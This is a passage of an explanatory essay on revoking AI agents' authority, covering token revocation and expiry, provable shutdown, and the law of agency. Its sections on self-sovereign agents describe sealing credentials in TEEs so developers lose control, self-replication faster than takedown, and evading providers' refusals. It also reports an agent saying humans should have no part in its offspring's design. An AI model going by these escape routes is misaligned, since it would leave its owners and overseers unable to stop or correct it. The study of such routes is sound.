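These rules suit a person logging out of an app better than an owner with a chain of agents. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026), another IETF draft, notes that RFC 7009 handles one token at a time and has no way to revoke everything that belongs to one agent. The RFC also doesn't provide for cascading, in which revoking an agent's permission also revokes those of its sub-agents, so a sub-agent's token can stay valid after the agent that requested it has lost its own.

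Some authority no longer depends on a token. An agent may have queued a job, and the program that later picks it up may never check the token again. Zhou and Zhang also point to retries. If a payment service's confirmation goes missing, an agent may resend the payment without knowing whether the original went through. A sub-agent may keep a copy of a document after losing access to the original.

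Even cancelling a task on the owner's own computer may not stop it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of several frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. A tool written for Python's asyncio, a system for running many tasks at once, stopped cleanly when cancelled. When the same logic ran in a separate thread or under Node, which runs JavaScript, it continued after cancellation and took effect, though the user sees the same cancel button in each case.

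### The bakery at ten o'clock

Suppose the owner discovers the rye flour at 10:00 and revokes the agent's permission. The issuer records this immediately and stops issuing tokens. But the marketplace checks tokens locally, and three items are still outstanding.

| Outstanding item | How it began | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's access token | Issued at 9:50 for 60 minutes | 10:50 |
| The sub-agent's access token | Issued at 9:30 for 24 hours | 9:30 the next day |
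| The standing order for flour | Accepted by the mill, with no end date | When the mill cancels it |

Until 10:50, the agent can spend whatever remains of the week's 500 euros. The sub-agent can read prices for 23 and a half hours after the revocation. This is harmless if its token allows nothing else, but if the agent gave it a copy of a token for placing orders, it could keep ordering flour overnight.

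The general rule is that authority ends at the latest expiry among all outstanding items, and never ends by itself if one of them has no expiry. If the items expire at times t₁ to tₙ, authority ends at

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

For the two tokens alone, T is 9:30 the next day. The standing order has no expiry, so including it makes T infinite.

Revocation can make any item it reaches end earlier. If the owner revokes at time r and the revocation takes dᵢ to reach item i, that item ends at tᵢ or r + dᵢ, whichever is earlier. Suppose the owner phones the mill, which cancels the standing order at 10:20. The sub-agent's token is now the last item to end, and T is again 9:30 the next day. If the marketplace had checked both tokens with the issuer, they would have stopped working shortly after 10:00 and T would be 10:20. Revoking the agent's own token faster does not change T while a slower item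 remains.

The calculation assumes that nobody can create new items after 10:00 and that the owner has a complete list. The list may be harder to get than the expiry times. The issuer may have a record of both tokens, but it has no record of a standing order at the mill. An owner who checks only the issuer's settings page might therefore conclude that nothing is left.

The issuer could have shortened the sub-agent's access with a simple rule that a sub-agent's token cannot outlast the token it came from. The agent renewed its own token every hour, at 8:50 and 9:50, and obtained the sub-agent's token in between, at 9:30. Under this rule, the sub-agent's access would have ended at 9:50, before the owner noticed anything wrong.

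### Proving that nothing is left

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines what it would take to show that a revoked permission can have no further effect. In its opening example, a remote program works for two clients, A and B. A's agent has put a job in the remote program's queue and made a reservation with a supplier. A cancels the task and receives confirmation, then revokes the token and sees that the agent's own program has shut down. All the usual signs suggest that the permission has ended, but the queue had already accepted the job, so the remote program can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

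A cannot have the remote program shut down, because B is still entitled to use it. But leaving it alone is unsafe, since A's old job might go ahead under B's permission.

Zhu and Wang's method in effect gives each permission a version number. When the owner revokes version 7, a central record moves to version 8, and the issuer stops creating or extending anything under version 7. Existing tokens still work at that point, so each service that can carry out an action installs a "fence", a check that rejects version 7 at the moment of commitment. The service also reports everything it accepted under version 7 before the fence was in place.

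Each of these reports can be true and still miss a message. One service may report that it has nothing waiting to go out, just before it sends a message, and another may report that nothing has come in, just before the message arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message between services a unique identifier and require the list of messages sent to match the list of those received, rejected or expired.

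Jobs with more than one client need a further rule. Suppose the bakery (A) and a neighbouring café (B) use the same price-comparing agent. If either client's permission is enough for a job, which Zhu and Wang write as {A}, {B}, the job can continue after the bakery revokes its permission, but only after an explicit switch to the café's permission. If the job requires both permissions, written {A, B}, it has to stop when the bakery revokes.

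A separate program then examines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts:

- "Quiescent" means that no service can accept a new action under the revoked permission, and that every earlier one is on record.
- "Not-Quiescent" means that the program has found something still live, such as an open job or a message in transit.
- "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for instance because a service has not replied.

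Silence alone never changes the status from "Indeterminate" to "Quiescent", however long the owner waits. Many existing systems are less strict. They display "task cancelled", which users naturally take to mean that the task has stopped.

A "Quiescent" verdict would not necessarily stop the flour deliveries either. Zhu and Wang count later deliveries as part of the original commitment if they need no new authorisation. If the mill accepted the standing order as a single purchase, the deliveries could continue even though the certificate was valid.

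Zhu and Wang tested the method on 17 cases and got the outcome they had specified in each. In the two cases that relied on cancellation alone, a job scheduled earlier still went through after the confirmation. It also went through when they retired the permission centrally but installed no fence. With the fence in place, the service rejected the same job in both cases. It also rejected the job after a restart and when a second program tried to act on out-of-date records.

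They also wrote a separate checker, which agreed with all 17 results. To test the checker, they altered records of the runs in 44 ways and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the changes would not be obvious. The checker rejected all 44.

The people who proposed the method also designed this small test suite, which ran without any live queue, payment service or agent platform. The comparison is the most useful result because the job was already scheduled in each version and only the fence stopped it. The tests don't show how often real agents leave work behind or whether companies would agree to install fences.

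Zhu and Wang prove mathematically that no test can reliably tell whether a service has stopped if the service neither lists its pending jobs nor blocks old permissions. Such a service might have nothing pending, or it might hold a delayed job that will place an order next week, and the owner receives exactly the same information in both cases. A checker that certifies the service as stopped is wrong if the delayed job exists, while a checker that never certifies it is wrong if the service really has stopped. Random guessing would not make a checker reliable either, because the evidence is the same in both cases.

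The proof applies only while the service is opaque. A trustworthy list of jobs or a fence would settle the question. So would an expiry time that the service reliably enforces, because the owner could wait for it to pass.

### The cost of cutting deeper

Chen and Su propose letting an owner revoke an agent by its identifier instead of token by token. The request includes a number that sets how far down the delegation chain the revocation extends, with 0 for that agent only and −1 for every sub-agent below it. In their example, one request ends the authority of an agent and three sub-agents and invalidates 15 tokens. The request can also suspend an agent for a set number of seconds or remove only some of its permissions.

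Cascading revocation would have invalidated the bakery's 24-hour token, as long as the marketplace learned of the revocation. It could also stop legitimate work. If the café shares the bakery's price-comparing agent, revoking that agent outright over the rye flour dispute would leave the café without prices. Chen and Su do not explain how to treat a sub-agent that works for two principals. Liu and colleagues' draft also invalidates everything below a revoked step, but it leaves chains that converge on the same agent to future extensions.

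*Global Token Revocation*, an IETF draft by Parecki (2026), describes an even less selective method. A security team or an outside login provider could ask an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens and require the user to log in again. That makes sense when a thief has taken over an account. But if the bakery owner only wanted to stop one purchasing agent, it could also disconnect the calendar and the accounting software.

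A more selective method removes a single link between two agents. In *VERA* (2026), a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authority still supports it. But somebody has to maintain an accurate record of who authorised whom, across companies that may not want to reveal their suppliers. If the record wrongly shows a second line of authority, the agent keeps access it should have lost.

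A service may also have to query the issuer about every step in a chain to notice that somebody has revoked one in the middle, which could mean five queries for one request in a five-step chain. Liu and colleagues concede that this may be impractical across companies or at high volume, and would then allow services to rely on short-lived permissions and notifications.

Automatic revocation adds the risk of false alarms. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that invalidate tokens all along a chain when an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. If a bakery's agent tripled its flour order before Christmas, that might look suspicious, and the bakery could lose its suppliers in the busiest week of the year. Suspending the agent for an hour while the owner checks would do less damage than cancelling everything, though a false alarm would mean a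 longer wait.

None of the three IETF drafts is an adopted standard. The security section of Chen and Su's April 2026 version contains only "TBD".

### Permissions that lapse by themselves

Short token lifetimes reduce the need for revocation. Liu and colleagues recommend that delegated tokens last 5 to 15 minutes. A ten-minute token issued to the bakery's agent at 9:50 would have expired at 10:00, and the issuer would have refused to renew it after the owner's revocation. The sample token in their draft lasts 45 minutes, which suggests that the recommendation is easy to overlook in practice.

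Web certificates went through a similar change. A certificate is a signed file that ties a website's name to a cryptographic key, and browsers check the signature locally, much as the marketplace checks its tokens. If thieves steal the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. But looking up whether each certificate had been revoked slowed browsing and revealed to issuers which sites people visited. When the issuer failed to answer, browsers commonly accepted the certificate anyway, because rejecting it would have blocked working websites during an issuer's outage. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the lookup.

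Browser makers and certificate issuers agreed on shorter certificate lifetimes, partly because revocation was unreliable. The maximum fell from five years in 2012 to 398 days in 2020 and 200 days in March 2026, and it is due to reach 47 days in 2029. Short lifetimes became practical because software could renew certificates automatically.

When an issuer does not respond, services that accept agents' tokens must likewise either turn away legitimate customers or risk accepting a revoked token. But the time limits used for certificates are unsuitable for these tokens. A certificate identifies a website, which usually changes little from month to month, whereas an agent with a spending token could empty an account in minutes.

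Frequent renewal has its own drawbacks. An agent that works around the clock on ten-minute tokens needs 144 a day, and a chain of five needs 720. If the issuer goes offline for longer than ten minutes, every agent that depends on it stops, including those doing urgent work.

A credential can also be designed to lapse unless a controlling program keeps sending a signal, often called a heartbeat. Zhu and Wang note that this limits how long an agent can keep its authority after losing its controller. Gray and Cheriton proposed the same principle in 1989 with "leases", which give computers that keep copies of shared files their rights only for a fixed term.

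A heartbeat is useful only if it stops when the agent is no longer wanted. If a program renews the bakery agent's token every ten minutes without checking whether anyone still wants the agent, the agent can run for years even though each token is short-lived. If the owner has to approve every renewal, the agent stops overnight while the owner sleeps. A sensible compromise would be to renew automatically for small purchases and require the owner's approval every few weeks, or before anything expensive. For high-stakes tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only until the task ends.

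Token expiry also does not protect against every copy of old permissions. In their paper on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang warn that restoring an earlier version of an agent from a backup may bring back its old identifier and permission records. A service would have to treat the restored agent as new and require it to obtain new permission.

Many passwords and API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect to a service, have no expiry date. If a developer accidentally publishes a key in a piece of code, deleting the code does not disable the key, and anyone who copied it can use it until somebody replaces it. That can take years, because the company may not have noticed the leak or may not know which of its own programs would break without the old key.

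Agents often use keys of this kind. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes their usual credentials as "exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets", meaning that anyone can copy them and that they give access to more than the task requires. It proposes keeping the key inside hardware, so that the agent can use it but not copy it. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out approved requests for the agent. The owner can then cut off the agent's access in one place. But every request depends on the intermediary, and a thief who breaks into it may find many users' credentials.

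### How far permissions are really irrevocable

Much of the difficulty comes from choices that companies could change with existing technology. The issuer could have given a price-comparing agent a token that lasted less than 24 hours and expired no later than the token it came from. Companies can also set expiry dates on keys, and when a key has none, it is usually because nobody considered the question.

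Stop controls also appear to be neglected. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their Index. Four agents had no documented stop option despite running autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only offered ways to stop all of a customer's agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A bakery that stopped a faulty purchasing agent would then also lose the agent that answers its customers. The researchers also found that users could not easily intervene in Browser Use or Perplexity's Comet once a task had begun.

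A control may exist even if the documentation does not mention it, but it is of little help in an emergency if users cannot find it. Many users may also not realize that a stop button halts the program but leaves its tokens valid, so any sub-agent or thief with a copy can still use them. Developers would need to make the button revoke the tokens too, and there are few technical obstacles to this when the same company runs the agent and issues the tokens.

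Other limits would remain even with careful engineering. A revocation takes time to reach other services, and a service that requires up-to-date information has to stop working when it cannot reach the issuer. Companies that accept a few minutes' delay in revocation to avoid such outages are making a reasonable trade. An owner also cannot confirm that an opaque service has stopped. But the owner can refuse to delegate through such a service, so even this limit depends partly on the owner's initial choice.

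"Irrevocable" is too strong a word for ordinary agents. The owner can usually withdraw an agent's access within minutes or hours, if the issuer issues short-lived tokens and somebody keeps a list of the access the agent has passed on. But the owner often cannot withdraw it instantly, everywhere, and with proof. The word fits better where someone has deliberately removed the means of stopping an agent, as with some that run on blockchains, and for commitments that outsiders have already accepted. The bakery's standing order needs no token to continue, so the owner has to persuade the mill to cancel it or rely on a legal right to cancel.

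## Agents built so that no one can stop them

The bakery owner can stop the agent's purchases because the marketplace checks the tokens, a company runs the software and a bank keeps the money. Some developers set out to build agents without these outside controls. A self-sovereign agent keeps itself running and pays its own costs without human involvement. To build one, a developer has to put the agent's rules, passwords and money where no one, including the developer, can reach them.

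### Removing the off switch

The first step uses a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers keep and check against one another. On some blockchains, such as Ethereum, people can publish programs called smart contracts, which hold and pay out cryptocurrency according to fixed rules. Every computer in the network runs the same program, so no single operator can turn it off. As Hu and Rong explain in *Sovereign Agents* (2026), nobody can change a published contract, not even its developer, unless the developer wrote that power into the code. Many developers include that power so they can fix mistakes, which means that making a contract unstoppable is the developer's choice.

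A contract cannot be the whole agent, because it does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction and pays a fee. Running a large language model inside a contract would also be far too expensive, because every computer on the network repeats every calculation. Simpler programs are feasible. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a contract meant to live "for itself, not as a tool for humans", and reports a successful trial in 2022 on a test network whose coins have no value.

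The language model therefore runs on an ordinary computer, and the second step is to keep that computer's owner from interfering. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read or change. The chip also produces a signed statement, called a remote attestation, that contains a fingerprint of the program it is running. Outsiders can compare this fingerprint with the published source code.

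Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how developers gave up control of TEE_HEE, an agent with its own account on X. They gave the program inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) the password to an email account that had no recovery options, and the program replaced it with a password it generated itself. It also changed the X account's password, linked the account to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. The developers could then neither log in nor reset the passwords. The agent's cryptocurrency wallet was easier to seal. Whoever holds a wallet's private key controls the money, so the program only had to create the key inside the TEE and never send it out.

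TEE_HEE was still easy to stop. The program released the passwords to its developers after seven days, relied on an outside company, OpenRouter, for its language model, and ran on a single machine that the developers could unplug. A TEE keeps people from steering an agent but not from switching off the computer. In October 2025, academic researchers also showed that someone with physical access to the machine could breach a TEE. Their attack, called TEE.fail, could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD chips with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars.

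The third step is to give the agent money for computing, so that it can move to another host when one drops it. Marketplaces such as Phala and io.net let people rent out spare computers for cryptocurrency. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) points out that an agent can already pay Venice.ai in cryptocurrency, without opening an account, to use open-weight models, which anyone can download.

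All three steps exist today, but people have so far only proposed an agent that combines them, earns a steady income, copies itself to new hosts without help and adapts when conditions change.

### How close existing agents come

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path to full self-sovereignty into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
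|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and computers that a sponsor pays for | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | The host shuts down its machine or account |
| 3 | Copy itself to new hosts | Hosts remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Change its own methods and code as well | No single organisation can |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least equals its operating costs:

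E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

An agent's costs include the model, outside tools, rented computers, transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about 200 dollars in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour to run. At those rates, an agent running nonstop would spend about 168 dollars a week on the model and have about 32 dollars left for everything else. The two figures describe different systems, and the blog income comes from a LinkedIn post, so the calculation shows only that breaking even is plausible.

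At level 3, the agent survives if it creates copies faster than others remove them, which Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. But average rates matter less if every copy depends on the same supplier, because a company that provides the model for a thousand copies could stop them all by closing one account.

No agent has reached level 4. Qu and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliability, because small errors build up over long tasks and an agent that rewrites its own code may break something that used to work. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which an agent completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved a lot since then, so earning enough to support themselves is probably a smaller obstacle than that figure suggests.

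Some agents already control large sums. *The algorithmic principal*, a peer-reviewed article, describes Luna, a blockchain-based AI that manages a treasury of several million dollars and pays people to work for it. But according to Qu and colleagues, most agents of this kind have a single source of income, usually a cryptocurrency they issue themselves, and a change in one platform's rules could cut off that income.

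The best-documented attempt is Spore.fun, which a team at Phala launched in December 2024. Each agent issued its own "meme coin", a cryptocurrency whose value rests mostly on jokes and publicity, and posted on X to attract buyers. It used the proceeds to rent computing inside TEEs. If the coin's total value reached 500,000 dollars, the agent could reproduce by copying its settings, with random changes, into new agents. If the coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to delete itself.

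For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,214 of the original agent's posts, traced transactions on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers. The agents funded themselves and reproduced as designed, and the original had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were gone, but the original was still running, with about 114,000 dollars in its wallet.

Traders known as snipers did much of the damage by watching the parent's wallet and buying up each new coin the moment it appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers. The developers changed the launch procedure twice to keep the snipers out. An agent that nobody controls can still be easy for strangers to manipulate. Users on X discovered that the agents remembered every reply they received, and repeated an insult until an agent began to use it.

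The agents also depended on X, which limits how often an account can post and requires a verified phone number from anyone using its developer tools. The developers had a kill switch that could end any agent. In *Sovereign Agents*, however, Hu and Rong write that even the developers cannot terminate a Spore.fun agent, and they call the project nearly as sovereign as possible. They do not mention the kill switch. The 2025 account is more credible here because it draws on interviews with the developers. Spore.fun showed that agents can pay their own bills and reproduce for a few months, but not that they are impossible to stop.

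### When the owner is gone

An ownerless agent is one that keeps running after its principal has died, dissolved, lost the keys or abandoned it. It need not be self-sovereign. If the bakery owner died, the agent might go on ordering flour until the bank froze the account or the agent's provider noticed an unpaid bill. An agent with sealed keys and its own wallet has no bank that could freeze its account and no bill that would go unpaid because its owner died.

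*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes three ways this second kind of agent can lose its owner. The owner may die or lose the private key. If the owner is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain, its members may gradually stop voting. Nothing on the blockchain shows whether an owner is dead or asleep. An agent that runs out of money is only frozen, and anyone could restart it decades later by sending it funds.

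The paper is speculative design, which invents a future to find problems before they happen. It presents a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting look for ways to defeat the standard, using language models to help play both attackers and defenders. In one round, thieves buy false evidence of a woman's death and take over her agents while she is alive. A rule that transfers valuable agents automatically when their owner dies also gives the heir a motive for murder. In the last round, an agent acquires a fake human identity and names that identity as its heir.

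None of this has happened. The exercise gives good reason to expect an inheritance rule would be hard to enforce, but it is not evidence that ownerless agents are common or dangerous.

Some people may want an agent to outlive them. In the *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, another speculative project, volunteers draft instructions for an agent that would act after their death. Hu and Long simulate these agents but do not activate them. One volunteer wanted the agent to keep retouching their social media photos forever. Such requests are usually harmless, but circumstances change. A human executor can refuse an instruction that no longer makes sense, but nobody could overrule an agent designed to carry out its instructions forever. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* survives because Brod refused.

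Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents to feral animals, which descend from domestic ones but live outside human control. The comparison works well for harm and responsibility. Feral animals do damage because they are good at surviving, not because anything has gone wrong with them. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. The law generally holds owners responsible for damage their animals do, but nobody is responsible for the same damage done by a feral animal.

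The comparison with feral animals is weaker on survival, because a feral cat catches its own food, while an agent has to buy computing power from somebody who can refuse to sell it. Hu and Fangting argue that agents are harder to get rid of, since a government can exterminate feral pigs as a last resort but cannot delete a contract from an unchangeable blockchain. That is true of the contract, but the language model runs on physical machines elsewhere, and a government can order their owners to turn them off.

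Feral animals also change over generations as they breed, while an abandoned agent with a fixed model and code might keep behaving the same way for years. Hu and Fangting expect an abandoned agent to drift from its owner's purpose as it gathers memories and as newer models replace the old one. Their evidence comes from Adam and Eve, two Spore.fun agents with identical code. After about two weeks of separate conversations, Adam posted that humans should have no part in designing its offspring, while Eve welcomed their help. The 2025 study attributes the split to the agents' different memories and to chance, and warns that nobody could reproduce it reliably. The split shows that what agents write can diverge quickly, but both agents had an active development team at the time, so it is weak evidence of what an agent would do after years alone.

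### The DAO and Tornado Cash

Two earlier blockchain programs show what people can do about software that its authors cannot recall. Neither was an AI agent.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016 it raised ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about 150 million dollars. In June an attacker found that the contract paid out money before updating the investor's balance, and used the flaw to withdraw the same investment repeatedly. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, worth about 50 million dollars.

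The contract's rules prevented the attacker from spending the ether for about four weeks. During that time, Ethereum's developers wrote new software that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the people running the network adopted this software on 20 July. A minority refused because they thought nobody should rewrite the record. They kept running the old version under the name Ethereum Classic, and the attacker's withdrawals remained valid on it.

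Hu and Fangting cite The DAO to show how hard it is to stop a single contract, since stopping it took a disputed change to the whole network. The case also shows that people can stop an "unstoppable" program, but only by acting together. Recovering the money depended on a four-week delay and on a theft so large that much of the community wanted it reversed. If an agent spends its money every hour, none will be left to recover by the time people agree on a change. A network that rewrote its record for every misbehaving agent would also lose the permanence that attracts its users.

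Tornado Cash is a set of Ethereum contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Many users pay into a common pool and later withdraw to new addresses, so outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. Some users want ordinary financial privacy, but others, including North Korean hackers, have used it to launder stolen money. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change the main contracts.

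In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts. Six users sued. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreign "property", and the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The following month a district court in Texas declared them unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

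Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court rejected his defence that the software ran by itself, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

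Giving up control of the contracts therefore did not protect their developers. Prosecuting a developer may deter others from releasing similar software, but it cannot stop a program that is already running. The contracts kept working throughout both trials. Prosecution also requires a developer whom the authorities can identify and arrest, so it would not help with an agent whose creator was anonymous or dead.

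### Who can still refuse

An agent that nobody can turn off may still need services from companies that can refuse to serve it. These include computing providers, model companies, exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are already blocking agents that can pay in cryptocurrency. Banks are an especially strong barrier because they check identity.

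Hu and Rong see less scope for refusal. *Sovereign Agents* describes a stack of layers that runs from undersea cables up through the internet, the blockchain, the computing marketplace and the TEE to the agent itself. At each layer, they argue, the operator has a good reason not to take responsibility for what happens above it. For example, a cable company carries encrypted traffic it cannot read, and someone who rents out a computer cannot see inside the TEE. They call the degree to which these systems resist interference "infrastructural hardness".

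These layers add protection, but the agent needs all of them at once, so any layer it cannot replace is also a place where it can fail. Hu and Rong themselves suggest that an agent's need to pay for computing may give outsiders leverage over it.

Tornado Cash shows what refusal can achieve. After the sanctions began, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze the USDC held at the listed addresses, and several companies blocked access to the contracts through their services. Some of the operators who add transactions to Ethereum also left out those involving Tornado Cash. Ethereum allows this because whoever assembles the next block of transactions chooses what goes into it, although Hu and Rong write that operators cannot do this without breaking the network's rules. In late 2022 most new blocks came from suppliers that left out sanctioned transactions. Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply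 but never stopped, because other operators still accepted its transactions, though users had to wait longer.

Refusing to serve an agent works poorly when the agent needs only one willing supplier. A stablecoin issuer can freeze its own coins, but ether has no issuer that can freeze it. An exchange can refuse to convert an agent's ether into dollars, but the agent doesn't need dollars if its computing provider accepts ether. Trading and lending services run by smart contracts, known as decentralised finance, already deal with any address that software controls, as Gong observes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026).

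Refusing an agent also requires recognising it. A person who rents out a computer through a marketplace cannot tell whether the sealed program running on it is a self-sovereign agent or one a hospital is using to analyse patient records. They could refuse all sealed programs, but that would turn away the hospital too.

If Anthropic or OpenAI closes an agent's account, the agent can switch to an open-weight model that it has downloaded, and no company can withdraw that copy. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their models not to use cryptocurrency unless a human has told them to. That could prevent accidents, but anyone with an open-weight model can train it to behave differently.

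The agent could also run that model on its own hardware, so that it no longer needs a computing provider. But the computer has to be in a building with electricity and an internet connection, and somebody has to install it and replace broken parts. An agent could hire people for this, since platforms such as RentAHuman already let agents pay for physical work. Those people, or anyone else with access to the building, could unplug the machine, and the police could find the people it hired. If the agent instead rents computers from many anonymous hosts, no single person matters much, but it has to keep earning the rent. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* calls the cost of computing the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI.

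Developers who want to profit from their agents also have a reason to keep some control. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. The copies can share a wallet with the developer, who can then withdraw the money they need to keep running. They can keep their own wallets and pay the developer a share of any surplus. Or they can keep everything. Qu and colleagues expect the first two to appear earlier because they pay the developer. The third would suit someone with other motives. *On the Loose* reports its author's meetings with people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sovereign agents deliberately, as performance art or because they believe computation can never be unsafe.

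Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot prevent them from existing. That seems right, since one willing host and one open-weight model may be enough. But if banks, large shops and social networks turned such an agent away, it would be of little use to most households or bakeries, even if it survived on cryptocurrency services. It could still do serious harm to people who never chose to deal with it. Networks of hijacked computers, run by relatively few people, have done such harm for decades.

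## How law treats powers that cannot be taken back

For centuries, courts have decided when people who give others power over their money and property can take it back. Usually, they can do so at any time. The main exceptions protect someone who would lose money if the power ended, such as a lender.

### Ending an agent's authority

Suppose the bakery owner hires a human buyer instead of an AI agent. The buyer has actual authority to place the orders they reasonably believe the owner wants. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, the owner can end that authority at any time, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, by telling the buyer. If the owner promised a year's work and revokes the authority in June, the buyer may be able to sue over the broken promise but cannot keep buying flour in the bakery's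 name.

The power to revoke is part of being a principal. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, note that a principal's right of control includes assessing the agent's work, giving instructions and ending the relationship. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, likewise define delegation as revocable when AI agents operate a user's online accounts. They distinguish it from transferring the account, which changes who is entitled to use it. Giving an agent access that the user can never withdraw is therefore close to making it a second owner of the account.

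The principal's death also ends the agent's authority, but only once the agent learns of it. Authority can lapse without death or revocation if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. A human buyer who hears that fire has destroyed the bakery's ovens should stop ordering flour. An AI agent that sees only price lists and stock levels would not know about the fire.

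These rules do not apply directly to software. Kleinberger's textbook on agency law (2011) states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Desai and Riedl say the law fits badly because software cannot consent to the relationship and does not fear penalties. A court could still apply the rules by analogy, or treat the program as a tool through which the owner makes contracts. In either case, the court would probably have to ask what the mill could reasonably believe about an order.

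### The mill that has not heard

If an owner dismisses a buyer without telling a mill the buyer dealt with, the law protects the mill through apparent authority. This is an agent's power to commit the principal when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has permission. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably hold that belief.

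*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the English case of *Drew v Nunn* (1879). A man had let a trader believe that his wife could buy goods on his behalf. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but she kept buying. He had to pay because the trader had received no notice.

The bakery owner could be in the same position. Suppose the owner revokes the AI agent's permission at ten o'clock, and twenty minutes later the agent orders another 100 euros of flour with a token that still works. If the mill has been filling the agent's orders for months and doesn't know about the revocation, the owner probably has to pay. If the owner phoned the mill at 10:05 to report the revocation, the mill can no longer rely on the agent's apparent authority.

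A second mill that has never dealt with the bakery has a weaker case, because it needs some sign from the owner that the agent had permission. The owner's marketplace profile might provide one if it describes the agent as the bakery's purchasing assistant. The token might also count, since the owner approved it, although the owner never showed it to the mill. The mill could argue instead that the owner knew it wrongly believed the agent had permission and did nothing. Under a separate rule in the Restatement, the owner can then be liable if the mill has already acted on that belief, for instance by milling a special order.

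The owner therefore has to notify other people as well as the agent. *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, a passage from an older treatise on contracts, requires notice to everyone who has dealt with the agent, and to anyone else who is likely to be misled because they knew of the arrangement. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the principal is responsible for managing apparent authority, which shifts the risk from the third party to the principal. This is fair because the owner knows about the revocation and the mill does not.

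Notice of revocation is harder to give when an agent can order from hundreds of suppliers in an hour. Blycha and colleagues argue that conventional notice cannot keep pace, which leaves the principal exposed until the notice arrives. They propose sending each revocation directly to the suppliers' computers, which would refuse further orders and record when the message arrived. A contract could specify that this message counts as notice and who bears any loss before it arrives. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own registry scheme, and they concede that legislation would have to settle whether a registry entry counts as notice to outsiders without such a contract.

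### When the giver cannot revoke

The main exception to free revocation comes from lending. In January 1820, Lewis Rousmanier borrowed 1,450 dollars from Hunt and offered his share of a ship, the *Nereus*, as security. On a lawyer's advice, he signed a power of attorney instead of a mortgage. It let Hunt sell three-quarters of the ship if the debt went unpaid. A mortgage would have meant changing the ship's papers or taking possession of it when it reached port. In March, Rousmanier borrowed another 700 dollars and gave Hunt a similar power over his share of the *Industry*. He died insolvent in May, having repaid only 200 dollars. Hunt tried to sell Rousmanier's shares in both ships, and the administrators of the estate objected.

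In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall began from the ordinary rule that the power to act for someone else ends when that person withdraws it. But Rousmanier had received a loan in exchange for promising not to revoke the power, so he could not have revoked it while he was alive. Otherwise, he could have taken the money and cancelled the lender's security the next day.

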